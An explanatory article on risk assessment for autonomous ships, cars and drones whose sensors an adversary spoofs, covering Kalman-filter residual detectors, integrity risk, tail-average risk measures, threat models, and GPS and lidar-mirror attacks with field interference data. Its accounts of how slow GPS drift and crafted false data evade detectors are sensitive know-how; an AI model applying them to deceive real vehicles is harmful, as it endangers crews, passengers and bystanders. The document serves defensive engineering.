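# Assessing risk in autonomous systems when an adversary feeds false data to their sensors

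## How an autonomous system turns sensor readings into action, and what risk means

An autonomous vehicle, ship or drone senses its surroundings only through instruments such as satellite-navigation receivers, compasses, radar and cameras, and it steers by their readings. An attacker who can make a sensor give false readings that look genuine, which engineers call deception or spoofing, can therefore steer the machine without touching its software or controls. Assessing the risk means working out how far false data could take the machine before anything raised an alarm, and how much harm would follow.

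In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys went aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, by invitation and fed counterfeit signals to her GPS receivers. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* describes the trial. The position on the bridge display began to drift sideways off the planned line, at first by half a metre per second. The captain corrected as he would for an ocean current and kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the line. Each correction took the real yacht further off to the other side, until she was running parallel to her route and roughly 700 metres from it. Some conditions favoured the attack: the transmitter was on the same vessel as the antennas, and the yacht's speed log, which measures speed through the water, was out of order. Bhatti and Humphreys argue that a working log would not have been enough to expose the slow drift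 in time. Interference at sea has since become common. On 28 February 2026, jamming and spoofing together disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in and around the Gulf, according to a count by the shipping-intelligence firm Windward cited in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026).

### From reading to rudder

An autonomous system usually processes sensor readings in several stages before it acts. A sensor converts a physical signal, such as light or radio waves, into raw data. Perception turns that data into information about the world. For example, a GPS receiver computes its position from the arrival times of satellite signals, and a neural network in a car marks out the pedestrian in a camera image. State estimation combines this information over time into a single best estimate of the machine's position, orientation and speed. A planner then chooses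 a path, and a controller operates the rudder, wheels or throttle to follow it.

Bhatti and Humphreys model the control end of this chain, for a large ship, as two nested loops. The inner loop, the course autopilot, compares the compass heading with the desired heading and turns the rudder to close the gap, without using GPS. The outer loop, the track-keeping system, compares the GPS position with the planned line and sets the desired heading. In their simulated ship, each metre of reported displacement to the right of the line shifts the desired heading 0.0028 radians to the left, so a report of 10 metres to the right produces a turn of about 1.6 degrees to the left. (A further term builds up while the displacement lasts and corrects for steady wind or current.) The turn brings the ship back to the line if the report is true, but takes it off the line if it was already there, even though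 the autopilot and rudder are working correctly. On the yacht, the captain did the track-keeping himself, but this makes little difference to the analysis because Bhatti and Humphreys model a human doing that job with the same equation.

Several instruments on a modern ship's bridge also share GPS position data, including the electronic chart, some radar display modes and the radio system that broadcasts the ship's position to nearby vessels. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* describes a ship on which one of three GPS units malfunctioned, probably because of its antenna. The chart, radars and broadcast system all used the same wrong position, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef that ships normally clear by about 1,500 metres.

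### The Kalman filter and its residual

The standard method of state estimation is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that repeats a short cycle. It predicts the present state from the last estimate, compares the prediction with the new sensor reading, and corrects the prediction by some fraction of the difference. On a ship the prediction comes from dead reckoning: the last position, carried forward by heading and speed through the water, with an allowance for current. For a single quantity the correction is

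new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

The difference in brackets is the residual, which navigation papers call the innovation. K is the gain, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves toward the reading. The gain is K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance the designer expects in the prediction error and R is the variance expected in the sensor error. K is closer to 1 when the prediction is less certain or the sensor is more precise.

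Suppose the prediction puts a ship 100 metres along a channel, with a standard deviation of 8 metres, and GPS has a standard deviation of 6 metres. Then P is 64, R is 36 and K is 0.64. If GPS reads 110 metres, the residual is 10 metres and the new estimate is 106.4 metres. Its standard deviation is 4.8 metres, lower than that of either the prediction or GPS alone, which is why designers use the filter. But if the true position was 100 metres and the GPS reading was false, the estimate is now wrong by 6.4 metres, and the next prediction starts from it. Bhatti and Humphreys's filter also estimates the current, so if the residual keeps the same sign, the filter can treat part of it as a current that does not exist.

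### Detectors, false alarms and missed detections

The system can also use the residual to detect that something is wrong. In the example above, as long as the prediction and sensor behave as expected, residuals scatter around zero with a variance of P + R, or 100, and a standard deviation of 10 metres. A detector is a test that raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold.

With a threshold of 30 metres, a healthy system with normally distributed errors will raise a false alarm in 0.27% of tests, or about once every six hours at one test a minute. If something shifts the reading by 20 metres, the missed detection rate is 84% per test. Lowering the threshold to 20 metres reduces that rate to 50%, but false alarms then come every 22 minutes, and the crew will soon switch the detector off. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both,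 the designer needs a better sensor, a better prediction or more readings.

Designers usually start from the rate of false alarms that the operator can tolerate. The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM*, on how an aircraft's receiver can check its satellites against each other, gives a civil-aviation limit for one kind of precise approach. The chance of losing the service, from all causes, must be no more than 8 in a million per 15 seconds. Bhatti and Humphreys allow their ship one false alarm a month. With a test about every 100 minutes, that permits a false-alarm probability of about 0.23% per test, which sets the threshold. Their detector squares the residual and divides by its variance, so that a single number covers both the north-south and the east-west error. On that scale the threshold is about 12.1, which corresponds to 3.5 standard deviations.

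A residual can come from comparing sensors as well as from a prediction over time. *Advanced RAIM* gives a simple example in which two instruments measure the same position, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and read 0 and 10. The best estimate is the average, 5. The difference between the readings, divided by √2 to give it unit variance, is about 7. Two healthy instruments would practically never produce a value that large, so at least one is probably wrong. If both readings had the same error, however, it would cancel out of the difference, and no threshold could reveal it. Any check that compares sensors therefore depends on an assumption about which sensors can go wrong together.

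### Three ways to put a number on risk

Risk combines the probability of a bad outcome with its severity. There are several ways to combine them, and the choice can change the result by a factor of a hundred. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) treats the loss from an operation as a random quantity and defines its risk as the deposit an imagined agency would demand from the owner before letting the robot operate. The table gives invented figures for one voyage of a crewless cargo ship.

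| Outcome of the voyage | Probability | Loss (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives on time | 90% | 0 |
| Arrives late | 5% | 20 |
| Scrapes the hull | 4% | 500 |
| Runs aground | 1% | 20,000 |

The average loss weights each loss by its probability. In thousands of dollars, it is 0.05 × 20 + 0.04 × 500 + 0.01 × 20,000 = 221, or $221,000. The tail average, or conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss over only the worst cases, here the worst 5% of voyages. Four in five of those are scrapes and one in five is a grounding, so the tail average is 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 20,000 = 4,400, or $4.4 million. The worst case is the largest loss in the table, $20 million.

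An owner with a thousand such ships could reasonably plan by the average. It is a poor guide for a single ship, because a deposit of $221,000 would not pay for even one scrape. Majumdar and Pavone similarly argue that a passenger would take little comfort from hearing that a self-driving car does not crash on average. They find the worst case too strict as a general rule, since a car that had to rule out every crash could never drive. The tail average lies between the average and the worst case, and unlike plain value-at-risk, it reflects how severe the worst losses are. Value-at-risk at the same 5% level is the loss that only one voyage in twenty exceeds, here $20,000. If a grounding cost ten times as much, value-at-risk would still be $20,000, but the tail average would rise to $40.4 million. Bank regulators moved from value-at-risk to the tail average in their 2014 guidelines on market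 risk.

Calculating either average requires the column of probabilities, but finding the worst case requires only the list of outcomes. This makes the worst case very useful when nobody can supply the probabilities, but the figure will be too low if the list omits the worst outcome. If the table had left out the grounding, for example, the worst case would have been $500,000.

### Alert limit and integrity risk

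Navigation engineers usually set an alert limit rather than assign a loss to every outcome. The limit is the largest error, in position or some other quantity, that they still consider safe. For the aircraft approach in *Advanced RAIM*, it is 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally. For a ship's sideways distance from its planned track, Bhatti and Humphreys give 1 kilometre as a typical value, and add that the limit must be well below the distance by which the route clears charted hazards. On the reef passage that gCaptain describes, where the normal clearance is 1,500 metres, a 1-kilometre limit would leave 500 metres for any other steering problems.

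Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit with no alarm. For the aircraft approach, the alarm must come within 6 seconds, and the integrity risk must stay below 2 in 10 million per approach. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) omits the alarm condition from the sentence that defines integrity risk, and notes that no standard definition seems to exist. Including the alarm makes the definition more useful when there is an adversary, because it then counts only the errors that nobody has had a chance to correct. Sources also differ on what counts as the error. The aviation chapter means the error in the computed position, whereas Bhatti and Humphreys mean the ship's whole departure from its intended line, including steering error.

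Integrity is a much stricter requirement than accuracy. On the same approach, the accuracy requirement is that 95% of vertical errors stay below 4 metres, which a receiver could meet while being wildly wrong one time in a thousand. Not every missed detection is an integrity failure, however. If the detector misses an error of 20 metres and the alert limit is 1 kilometre, the error does not matter yet. An alarm while the ship is still inside the limit causes an interruption, and a timely alarm when the ship is outside it gives the crew a chance to act.

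A single threshold loses information about severity, since an undetected error of 1.1 kilometres counts the same as one of 5 kilometres. Majumdar and Pavone criticise all limits on the probability of crossing a threshold for this reason. They argue that such limits suit events that either happen or do not, such as a collision, but fit poorly when losses vary widely beyond the threshold. For a ship near a reef, a single threshold is tolerable if the alert limit is set according to where the reef is.

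### Fault, noise, jamming and deception

Noise, faults, jamming and deception can all cause an error beyond the alert limit. Noise is random sensor error that does not depend on the system's defences or on the harm it would do. A fault is an unintended component breakdown. Jamming drowns out a signal so that the sensor reports nothing usable. Deception makes the sensor report something false that looks genuine.

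A fault led to the grounding of the cruise liner Royal Majesty in June 1995, which Bhatti and Humphreys retell. Shortly after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning from compass and speed, and neither the crew nor the autopilot detected the change. The position error grew to 31 kilometres, the crew misidentified one buoy and disregarded the absence of another, and the ship ran onto shoals near Nantucket. Manufacturers afterwards made bridge systems show the loss of satellite signals more clearly, and a second GPS unit became standard equipment. But when an adversary sends a counterfeit GPS signal, there is no signal loss to show, and both units receive the counterfeit.

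## Why deliberate deception breaks risk models built for sensor noise

A designer who tunes a filter or detector for sensor noise usually assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated from one reading to the next and from one sensor to another. The designer also assumes that the size of an error doesn't depend on how the system checks for it or how much damage it would do. Natural errors break some of these assumptions too. For example, signals that reflect off a cliff can shift a GPS position in the same direction for minutes. The designer can measure such errors in advance and allow for them, but an adversary can adapt to those allowances and break all of the assumptions at once.

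### Bias and drift

Suppose a ship at anchor averages 100 GPS readings, each with a random east-west error of standard deviation 5 metres. If the errors are independent and average zero, the standard deviation of the average is 5/√100, or 0.5 metres. Now suppose an attacker shifts every reading 3 metres east. The standard deviation is still 0.5 metres, but the average is now centred 3 metres too far east. Taking 10,000 readings reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 metres but doesn't reduce the shift, so more data only makes the crew surer of a wrong position. Under the noise model, the average of 100 readings should be more than 2 metres off, east or west, about once in 16,000 attempts, but with the shift this happens 98% of the time.

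Assuming a noisier sensor does not solve the problem. A designer who sets the standard deviation at 30 metres instead of 5 expects an error of about 3 metres after averaging 100 readings, which happens to match the attacker's shift. After 10,000 readings the expected error falls to 0.3 metres, but the shift is still about 3 metres.

Whether errors are independent over time matters most when they accumulate. A false position might move 10 centimetres sideways every second. After an hour, it is typically about 6 metres off if each step goes left or right at random, but 360 metres off if every step goes the same way. A drift of 0.1 metres per second is the slowest that Bhatti and Humphreys consider. Each step is much smaller than the ordinary scatter of a GPS reading, so a test that looks at one reading at a time has very little to detect. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor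 Faults/Attacks* (2017) suggests using the history of measurements, which helps most against small, persistent false data.

### One signal, two receivers

If each of a ship's two GPS receivers fails with probability 1 in 10,000 per hour, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability 1 in 100 million. That is about once in 11,000 years of continuous operation. But if a false signal reaches both antennas with probability 1 in 100,000 per hour, joint failure becomes a thousand times more likely, or about once in 11 years. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several sensors fail together from one cause. Making each receiver ten times more reliable, or adding a third one receiving the same signal, would barely change the figure.

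Some checks only appear to be independent. A crew can compare the radar echoes of nearby ships with the positions those ships broadcast. Bhatti and Humphreys warn that the broadcasts are easy to manipulate and also depend on GPS, so interference across an area corrupts both the ship's own position and the check. Drasar (2022), in *Perception of the Environment*, describes the same problem in software agents that defend computers. If an attacker controls the operating-system functions that handle every query, adding more monitoring tools will not reveal the intruder, because they all rely on those functions.

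An assessor therefore has to identify the physical signal each sensor depends on and who could alter it. Even sensors that share nothing may not fail independently, since one attacker can target several of them. Bhatti and Humphreys treat radar and sonar as trustworthy in their analysis, but add that both can be deceived and that a fuller analysis would consider a coordinated attack on GPS, radar and sonar.

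### Errors that depend on the defence and the stakes

In the filter example above, a detector with a 30-metre threshold missed a 20-metre shift 84% of the time. That figure applies when the size of the shift is unrelated to the threshold, but an attacker who knows the threshold can choose the shift based on it. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) points out that a higher threshold gives such an attacker more room to falsify data undetected, and suggests changing the threshold at random from time to time. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) covers an extreme case, in which the false data leave the residuals with the same normal distribution they had before the attack. A detector that squares and scales the residuals then raises alarms no more often than usual, so its measured missed-detection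 rate does not show how likely it is to miss this attack.

Deliberate deception also changes the best way to spend a defence budget. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, find that a planner facing chance should concentrate money where it reduces harm most, while a planner facing an opponent should spread it so as to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site.

In a hypothetical example, a false position would cost a port $9 million at approach A and $8 million at approach B. The port can afford four improvements, each of which cuts the loss by $1 million at A or $2 million at B. If a false position is equally likely at either approach, the port should make all four improvements at B, which eliminates the loss there and brings the average loss to $4.5 million. But an opponent who can see this will choose A and cause the full $9 million loss. Making three improvements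 at A and one at B would leave a loss of $6 million at each approach. The average loss would be higher, but the most an opponent could cause would fall by a third from $9 million.

An attacker can also choose the timing. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham discuss the short exchanges of coded messages that bank machines and other computers use to identify each other. They write that a hostile opponent in such a system can produce answers that are wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrast this with programming Murphy's computer, which has to cope only with random errors and mistakes, as Schneier (2001) explains in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*.

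On a 100-hour voyage, a ship might spend one hour in a channel so narrow that a false position could run it aground. If a brief GPS fault strikes 1% of voyages at a random hour, it will occur in the channel on 1 voyage in 10,000. If an attacker strikes 1% of voyages but waits for the channel, the attack will occur there on 1 voyage in 100. The attacks are as frequent as the faults but 100 times as likely to happen where they could ground the ship. Attackers can also research their options before choosing one. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives this as a reason why risk methods built for natural and engineered hazards do not carry over to terrorism.

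### Deception as a fault that someone controls

Bhatti and Humphreys write that "fraud is different from faults". Some drilling vessels have a backup positioning system that does not use satellites, but its designers had obvious faults and lost signals in mind. Bhatti and Humphreys nevertheless start from fault detection, which had four decades of research behind it. They describe deception as a special kind of sensor fault in which a strategist with malicious intent has some control over how the fault behaves.

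Much of the theory still applies when the errors are deliberate. The residual is still the right place to look for false data, and integrity risk is still the right measure. Bhatti and Humphreys note that most fault-detection methods are instead designed to raise the alarm as fast as possible, regardless of whether the error has become dangerous.

Every part of the risk model that assumes faults occur without intent has to change. A defender does not know when an attack will start, so Bhatti and Humphreys average the integrity risk over all possible start times. They also set the probability of attack to one. Their test penalises any departure from the prediction. Tuning it to one pattern of movement in the false position would detect that pattern sooner, but an attacker could choose another. If the tests are too frequent, no single residual stands out, and if they are too far apart, the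 attacker can finish between two of them. Bhatti and Humphreys therefore pick the interval that gives the lowest risk against the worst drift speed in a range they consider reasonable.

This is not quite a worst case over all attacks. The most dangerous undetectable pattern depends on the defender's test, and Bhatti and Humphreys say it may not be the steady drift they assume. They looked for an equilibrium, meaning a test and an attack where neither side could gain by changing only its own choice, but did not find one. Their figures therefore hold for the family of attacks they specified, although they report that more elaborate strategies lead to similar patterns.

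Fault tolerance can also help an attacker avoid detection. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), on industrial control systems, observes that most detectors cannot tell an attack from a faulty sensor. A system that tolerates brief faults, such as bad GPS readings in a tunnel, might also tolerate false data that imitate them. The risk calculation should therefore treat any such tolerance as something an attacker can exploit.

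### Interference aimed at someone else

Most of the false signals that reach civilian ships and aircraft seem to be meant for other targets. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* reports that the senders largely want to misdirect military aircraft and drones, but transmit so widely that airliners pick up the signals too. In the Gulf, states may be misdirecting Iranian-built drones and disrupting their own sea and air traffic as a result, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*. Hunt's *GPS jamming is emerging as an increasingly prevalent — and troubling — weapon* reports that within a day of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran, ships nearby appeared to be at airports and at a nuclear power plant.

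*Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (Clements, Ellis et al., 2025) distinguishes broadcast spoofing from targeted spoofing. A targeted attacker has to track the victim precisely and tailor the false signals to its motion in real time, which is expensive but lets the attacker pull the victim gradually away from its true path. A broadcast attacker sends the same signals to everyone in the area, and a ship's position or clock reading typically jumps suddenly when it receives them. Basic checks easily catch such a jump, but many receivers in service lack even those.

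Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the signals are not tailored to individual ships, in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*. They searched ten weeks of position broadcasts from around the world for places where many ships made impossible movements together, and found 31, at least 22 with strong evidence of spoofing. Off Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to leap to the same airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations in the fighting. No crew would believe such a position, and Raymaker and colleagues infer that the ships were probably bystanders. In the Red Sea, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 after its reported position jumped onto a straight false track, and it stayed aground for more than five weeks. Other ships had shown tracks at the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, months before, so the pattern was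 evidently not designed for the MSC Antonia.

This kind of interference does not fit a noise model, because the errors are large, persistent and common to every receiver in the area. It also does not fit a model of a strategic attacker, because nobody is tailoring the signal to the ship's detector.

| | Sensor noise | Interference aimed at others | Deception aimed at this ship |
|---|---|---|---|
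| Average error | Zero | Often kilometres | Chosen by the attacker |
| Over time | Unrelated | Persists for minutes to days | Chosen by the attacker |
| Between receivers | Unrelated | Shared across the area | Shared wherever the signal reaches |
| Response to the detector | None | None | Adapts if the attacker knows it |
| Link to the stakes | None | Through geography and conflict | Attacker picks time and place |

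A severe-weather model is the closest fit for interference that does not adapt to a system's checks. The assessor estimates how often interference occurs in each region and season, assumes that it affects all satellite receivers at once, and takes the size and shape of the errors from recorded episodes. Ordinary detection rates apply because the signal does not adapt. If a ship meets 12 episodes a year and its checks catch 99% of them, it will miss one about every eight years. The 99% rate would be of very little use for predicting how often the checks would miss an attacker who had studied them.

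The rate of interference has to be measured locally. If a ship sails 8,000 hours a year and spends 80 of them in a zone where interference is present 10% of the time, averaging over the year gives one affected hour in a thousand. That understates the rate inside the zone by a factor of 100. The danger may also be greater where interference occurs, since some of the zones that Raymaker and colleagues found are in confined waters such as the Strait of Hormuz. This overlap raises the risk even if nobody planned it.

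Their data are better suited to this model than to showing that targeted attacks are rare. The search excluded displacements under 5 kilometres, episodes under 30 minutes and anything that affected only one ship, so it would have missed an attack like the one on the yacht in 2013. Clements and colleagues call targeted spoofing the least common form because it is complex and narrow in scope, not because they counted cases.

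### When a noise or fault model is good enough

Few real attackers are as well informed and patient as the one in a worst-case model, and designing for that attacker costs money. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and utility meters in which most security failures came from opportunists exploiting blunders in design or management. Drasar grants that making perception as trustworthy as possible may be too expensive. These are good reasons to use a simpler model in the several situations where it gives the right answer.

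According to *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a false signal too weak to capture the receiver acts as additional noise and makes the position less precise, much as jamming does, so a larger variance describes it well. Crude false data can also be detected. *Resilient Set-based State Estimation for Linear Time-Invariant Systems Using Zonotopes* (2022) describes an estimator that keeps every state consistent with its sensors, instead of a single best guess. It automatically discards a sensor whose false values are very large, because no state fits them, and can eventually expose random false values even when they lie within the noise bounds.

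Sometimes the attacker's influence is too small to matter. A false GPS signal can affect a ship's gyrocompass, which uses latitude and speed from GPS to correct itself. Bhatti and Humphreys estimate that outside the polar regions, position errors of tens of kilometres shift the compass heading by only about a degree, and they leave the effect out of their model. A one-degree heading error puts a ship about 175 metres off course after 10 kilometres, which is negligible in mid-ocean but may not be in a narrow channel. A reasonable rule is to calculate the error with and without the attacker's influence, and keep the simpler model if the worst permitted deception leaves the error well inside the alert limit.

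A detector that raises no alarm doesn't show that a noise model is good enough, since false data can leave the residuals looking normal. Better evidence comes from a comparison with something the attacker cannot reach, such as radar ranges to charted landmarks or a receiver at a surveyed point outside the area of the suspected signal. The errors should average zero, show no long runs in one direction, and be unrelated from sensor to sensor. Tests with random false data are weaker evidence. *Mahalanobis distance-based robust approaches against false data injection attacks* (2021), on power grids, reports that most earlier researchers modeled attacks by picking some sensors at random and adding a normally distributed error to each. This only adds noise with a larger variance, so passing such a test doesn't show that a system can withstand deliberate deception.

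Testing cannot establish very small probabilities. To support a joint failure rate below 1 in 100 million per hour with 95% confidence, an operator would need about 300 million hours without a joint failure, or 34 years for a thousand ships running continuously. The operator has to argue instead from what the sensors share, and engineers often get such arguments wrong. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a set of Honeywell slides, Driscoll complains that designers dismiss as "not credible" failures that can happen far more often than the requirements allow.

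A record free of deliberate interference also goes out of date. According to Aviation Week, spoofing was generally not a problem for airlines before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), written for air traffic control organisations, dates the rapid rise in deliberate interference to late 2023. An airline's records up to 2021 would have been good evidence for a noise model, but long-haul operators have since reported interference on nearly all flights from Europe to eastern destinations.

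## Stating what the adversary can do to the sensors

Where deliberate deception is possible, an assessor has to state which sensor errors an adversary could cause, because a single variance cannot summarize them. This written statement, called a threat model, specifies which sensors the adversary can reach, what it knows, how much it can change the readings and for how long. Any limit on harm that the assessor later calculates holds only for attacks that the threat model allows, so a mistake in the threat model carries through to that limit.

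### The fields of a threat model

In a hypothetical case, a cargo ship sails past a coast at 15 knots, 10 kilometres offshore. The assessor assumes that an adversary wants to run the ship aground using one GPS transmitter on a 100-metre hill.

| Field | Entry for this ship | Rule for the false data |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Run the ship aground with no alarm | The assessor looks for the false data that push her furthest toward the shore |
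| Sensors reached | Both GPS receivers, but not the compass, speed log or radar | Identical on both receivers, zero on every other sensor |
| Knowledge | The detector, its threshold and the planned route | May depend on all of these |
| Size | Any position on Earth | No limit on a single reading |
| Distance and line of sight | Up to 64 km from the hill | Zero beyond that distance |
| Duration | About 4.5 hours | Zero before and after |
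| Tracking | Follows the ship's true position throughout | May change with her true position |
| Cost | One transmitter | No second period of false data further along the coast |

The entries for distance and duration come from geometry. GPS signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curve limits the range of a transmitter on the ground. Raymaker and colleagues give the distance in kilometres as 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights in metres of the transmitter and the ship's antenna. With the antenna 30 metres above the water, this comes to 64 kilometres. The ship is then within range for 126 kilometres of its route, or about four and a half hours. A transmitter on an aircraft at 1,000 metres would increase the range to 153 kilometres and the time to 11 hours. This time limit would not apply to a ship anchored off the same coast, and an attacker on board, as on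 the yacht in 2013, would not need a line of sight from the shore.

An adversary who cannot track the ship is limited to broadcast spoofing, which gives every receiver the same false position. Each ship's error would then equal its distance from that position, so the adversary could not control the error on any particular ship.

The cost field records which adversaries the assessor has decided to cover, while the other fields describe what is physically possible. A state could place transmitters all along the coast, and the assessor would have to lengthen the duration to include that case.

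### From the fields to a set of allowed attacks

For each sensor at each moment,

reading = true value + noise + false data

For the calculation, the assessor treats an attack as a list of the false data for every sensor at every moment of the voyage. The rules in the right-hand column determine which lists the threat model allows. For example, they allow a list that adds 50 metres to both GPS positions for an hour while the ship is near the hill, but not one that also changes the speed log or continues after the ship leaves the area. The assessor then searches the allowed lists for the one that does the most harm.

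This search is worthwhile even though the threat model sets no limit on the size of the false data, because the detector limits what the adversary can report without raising an alarm. In this example the compass, speed log and radar still give true readings, so a GPS position in another ocean would disagree with them, producing a large residual and an alarm.

The adversary's possible actions should also include jamming, which blocks a reading instead of falsifying it. An adversary can combine jamming with spoofing. A receiver that uses several of the four global satellite systems (GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou) can compare them. Researchers quoted by GeoGarage (2025) report that the interference systems in use typically spoof GPS and jam the other three, which prevents the comparison. They consider it complex and costly to imitate all four. *Navigating Turbulence*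 (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025), however, calls it straightforward to target several systems at once. Both could be right if attackers currently have no need to spoof more than GPS. It is therefore safer to assume that the adversary can falsify all four, since attackers would have a reason to do so if ships began comparing them.

### What attackers have achieved, sensor by sensor

An assessor can start filling in these fields for a car, robot or drone by using *SoK*, in which Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers published between 2015 and 2025. They sorted the attacks into 34 kinds and recorded the sensor targeted, the knowledge the attacker needs and the conditions for success. The attacks target cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance by timing laser pulses) and inertial sensors (which measure acceleration and rotation).

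Vehicles can also receive false information from each other. On ships, it usually comes through the position broadcasts that vessels use to avoid collisions. Kessler and Zorri, in *AIS Spoofing*, describe how false broadcasts developed from research demonstrations into a serious threat at sea. A legitimate ship can also broadcast a false position because its own receiver has been deceived, a problem that Humphreys emphasises in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. The threat model needs to include this case because checking who sent a message would expose only an impostor.

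| Sensor or source | What attackers made false | Where | What limited them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Position and time | At sea and in flight | Line of sight; precision of metres at best; other sensors that disagree |
| Lidar, using lasers | Added or hid objects | On particular lidar models, with some results only in simulation | Narrow angles; few false points; poor results at close range; newer lidars that vary their pulse timing |
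| Lidar, using mirrors | Added a car, hid a traffic cone | Car park at up to 8 km/h; collisions only in simulation | One family of lidar, dry weather, low speed |
| Camera | Misread signs, missing or invented objects, wrong distances | Experiments with stickers and projected images; software tests | Lighting, distance and viewing angle |
| Radar | Added, hid or moved objects | Research experiments with transmitters and passive tags | Signal loss with distance; precise and continuous control |
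| Inertial sensors | Acceleration and rotation | Research experiments, some only in the laboratory | Very short range, exact aim, shielding |
| Messages between ships | Positions of other vessels | At sea | The receiving ship's own radar |

The evidence is strongest for satellite navigation, where attacks affect working ships and aircraft every day. For the other sensors on a vehicle, it comes mostly from experiments on one sensor at a time. Zhang and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combined several sensors. In such a system, a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the lidar data. The other 55 results therefore show what an attacker can do to a sensor, but not what the vehicle would do.

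Two properties that Zhang and colleagues recorded for each attack would be useful additions to the size and duration fields. Precision is how closely the attacker can control the error, and continuity is how reliably the attack works from one camera image or lidar scan to the next. They rate continuity as high only if the attack succeeds in at least 90% of images or scans. Even a 90% success rate may not be enough if the attacker has to deceive the vehicle for some time. If each attempt were independent, the attack would work six times in a row 53% of the time, and ten times in a row, which is one second for a typical lidar, 35% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a sticker that works from one angle will probably work a tenth of a second later. But Zhang and colleagues report that sustaining a prediction error over six images is substantially harder than causing it in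 one.

Many of the experiments also gave the attacker detailed knowledge of the system. Attacks designed without access to the system's internals are usually weaker. One method chose its false GPS positions using the victim's lidar data, which Zhang and colleagues think a remote attacker would be unlikely to have. An assessor might reasonably assume that a passing stranger lacks this kind of knowledge, but that a former employee, or anyone who could buy the same vehicle and study it, may have it.

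### Hiding a cone and inventing a car with mirrors

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments that followed an attack from the sensor through to the movement of a real car. The adversary knows the road layout and roughly where lidar is mounted on cars, and places mirrors by the roadside before the car arrives. It has no access to the car's software and transmits nothing. The mirrors for the main tests cost about $60.

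A lidar calculates an object's position as if each pulse travels straight out and straight back. If a pulse hits a mirror 6 metres away, bounces to a wall 4 metres from the mirror and returns the same way, the lidar records an object 10 metres away in the original direction, behind the mirror. If the mirror sends the pulse elsewhere, the lidar records nothing where the real object stands, or records a patch of ground.

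To test whether a mirror could hide an object, Yahia and colleagues parked a car with a roof-mounted lidar 4 metres from a half-metre-tall traffic cone and placed a 60-by-40-centimetre mirror between them. They did two ten-second runs at each of four mirror angles, which produced about 800 scans. The cone disappeared at every angle, and the car's software marked the space as free. Since nothing moved during a run, this is closer to eight tests than to 800. Their self-driving tests used invented objects, not the hidden cone, so they did not test whether a car would drive into a hidden object.

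To create a phantom object, the researchers set up two, four or six mirror tiles, each 30 centimetres square, and drove toward them at 8 kilometres per hour. With two tiles, the software reported an unknown object. It reported a car with 65% confidence with four tiles and 74% with six. The researchers then had Autoware, an open-source driving system, drive the car toward the six tiles. The car stopped for the phantom at all three mirror angles they tried. At the shallowest angle, the phantom appeared only when the car was a few metres away, and the car braked abruptly. At the steepest angle, the phantom appeared well before the turn, and the car stopped early.

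These results justify including mirrors in the threat model for a car that relies on lidar, at least at low speed in dry weather. The evidence is weaker for cars that also check a camera. Yahia and colleagues suggest such a check but did not build it into the driving software, and they point out that cameras and lidars often disagree even without an attack, for example in the dark. A thermal camera showed nothing warm where the lidar reported a car. The rear-end collisions in the same paper happened only in a simulator, where a following car failed to brake in time.

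### Interference in the field, 2024 to 2026

Field data show which entries in a threat model attackers already achieve outside experiments. The main counts measure different things.

| Area and period | Count | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft worldwide, 2024 | 1,000 to 1,500 flights a day from about May, under 500 from about September | Spoofing | Felux and colleagues |
| Aircraft near Kaliningrad, December 2024 | Over 3,000 flights | Spoofing | Felux and colleagues |
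| Ships worldwide, late November 2024 to early February 2025 | 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships | Impossible movements from any cause | Raymaker and colleagues |
| Gulf, 28 February 2026 | More than 1,100 ships | Jamming and spoofing | Windward, cited by Hunt |
| Gulf, 28 February to 3 March 2026 | 1,735 events on 655 ships | GPS interference of any kind | Lloyd's List Intelligence, cited by Hunt |

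Windward counted more ships in a single day than Lloyd's List Intelligence, another maritime data firm, counted over several days, so the two must have used different tests. The choice of test can change the count greatly. Around the Canary Islands, Raymaker and colleagues found 7 affected ships in the peak month using a strict definition and 403 using a loose one. At 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, their method flagged no more than 1% of ships at any port. This suggests that heavy traffic alone does not produce many false detections.

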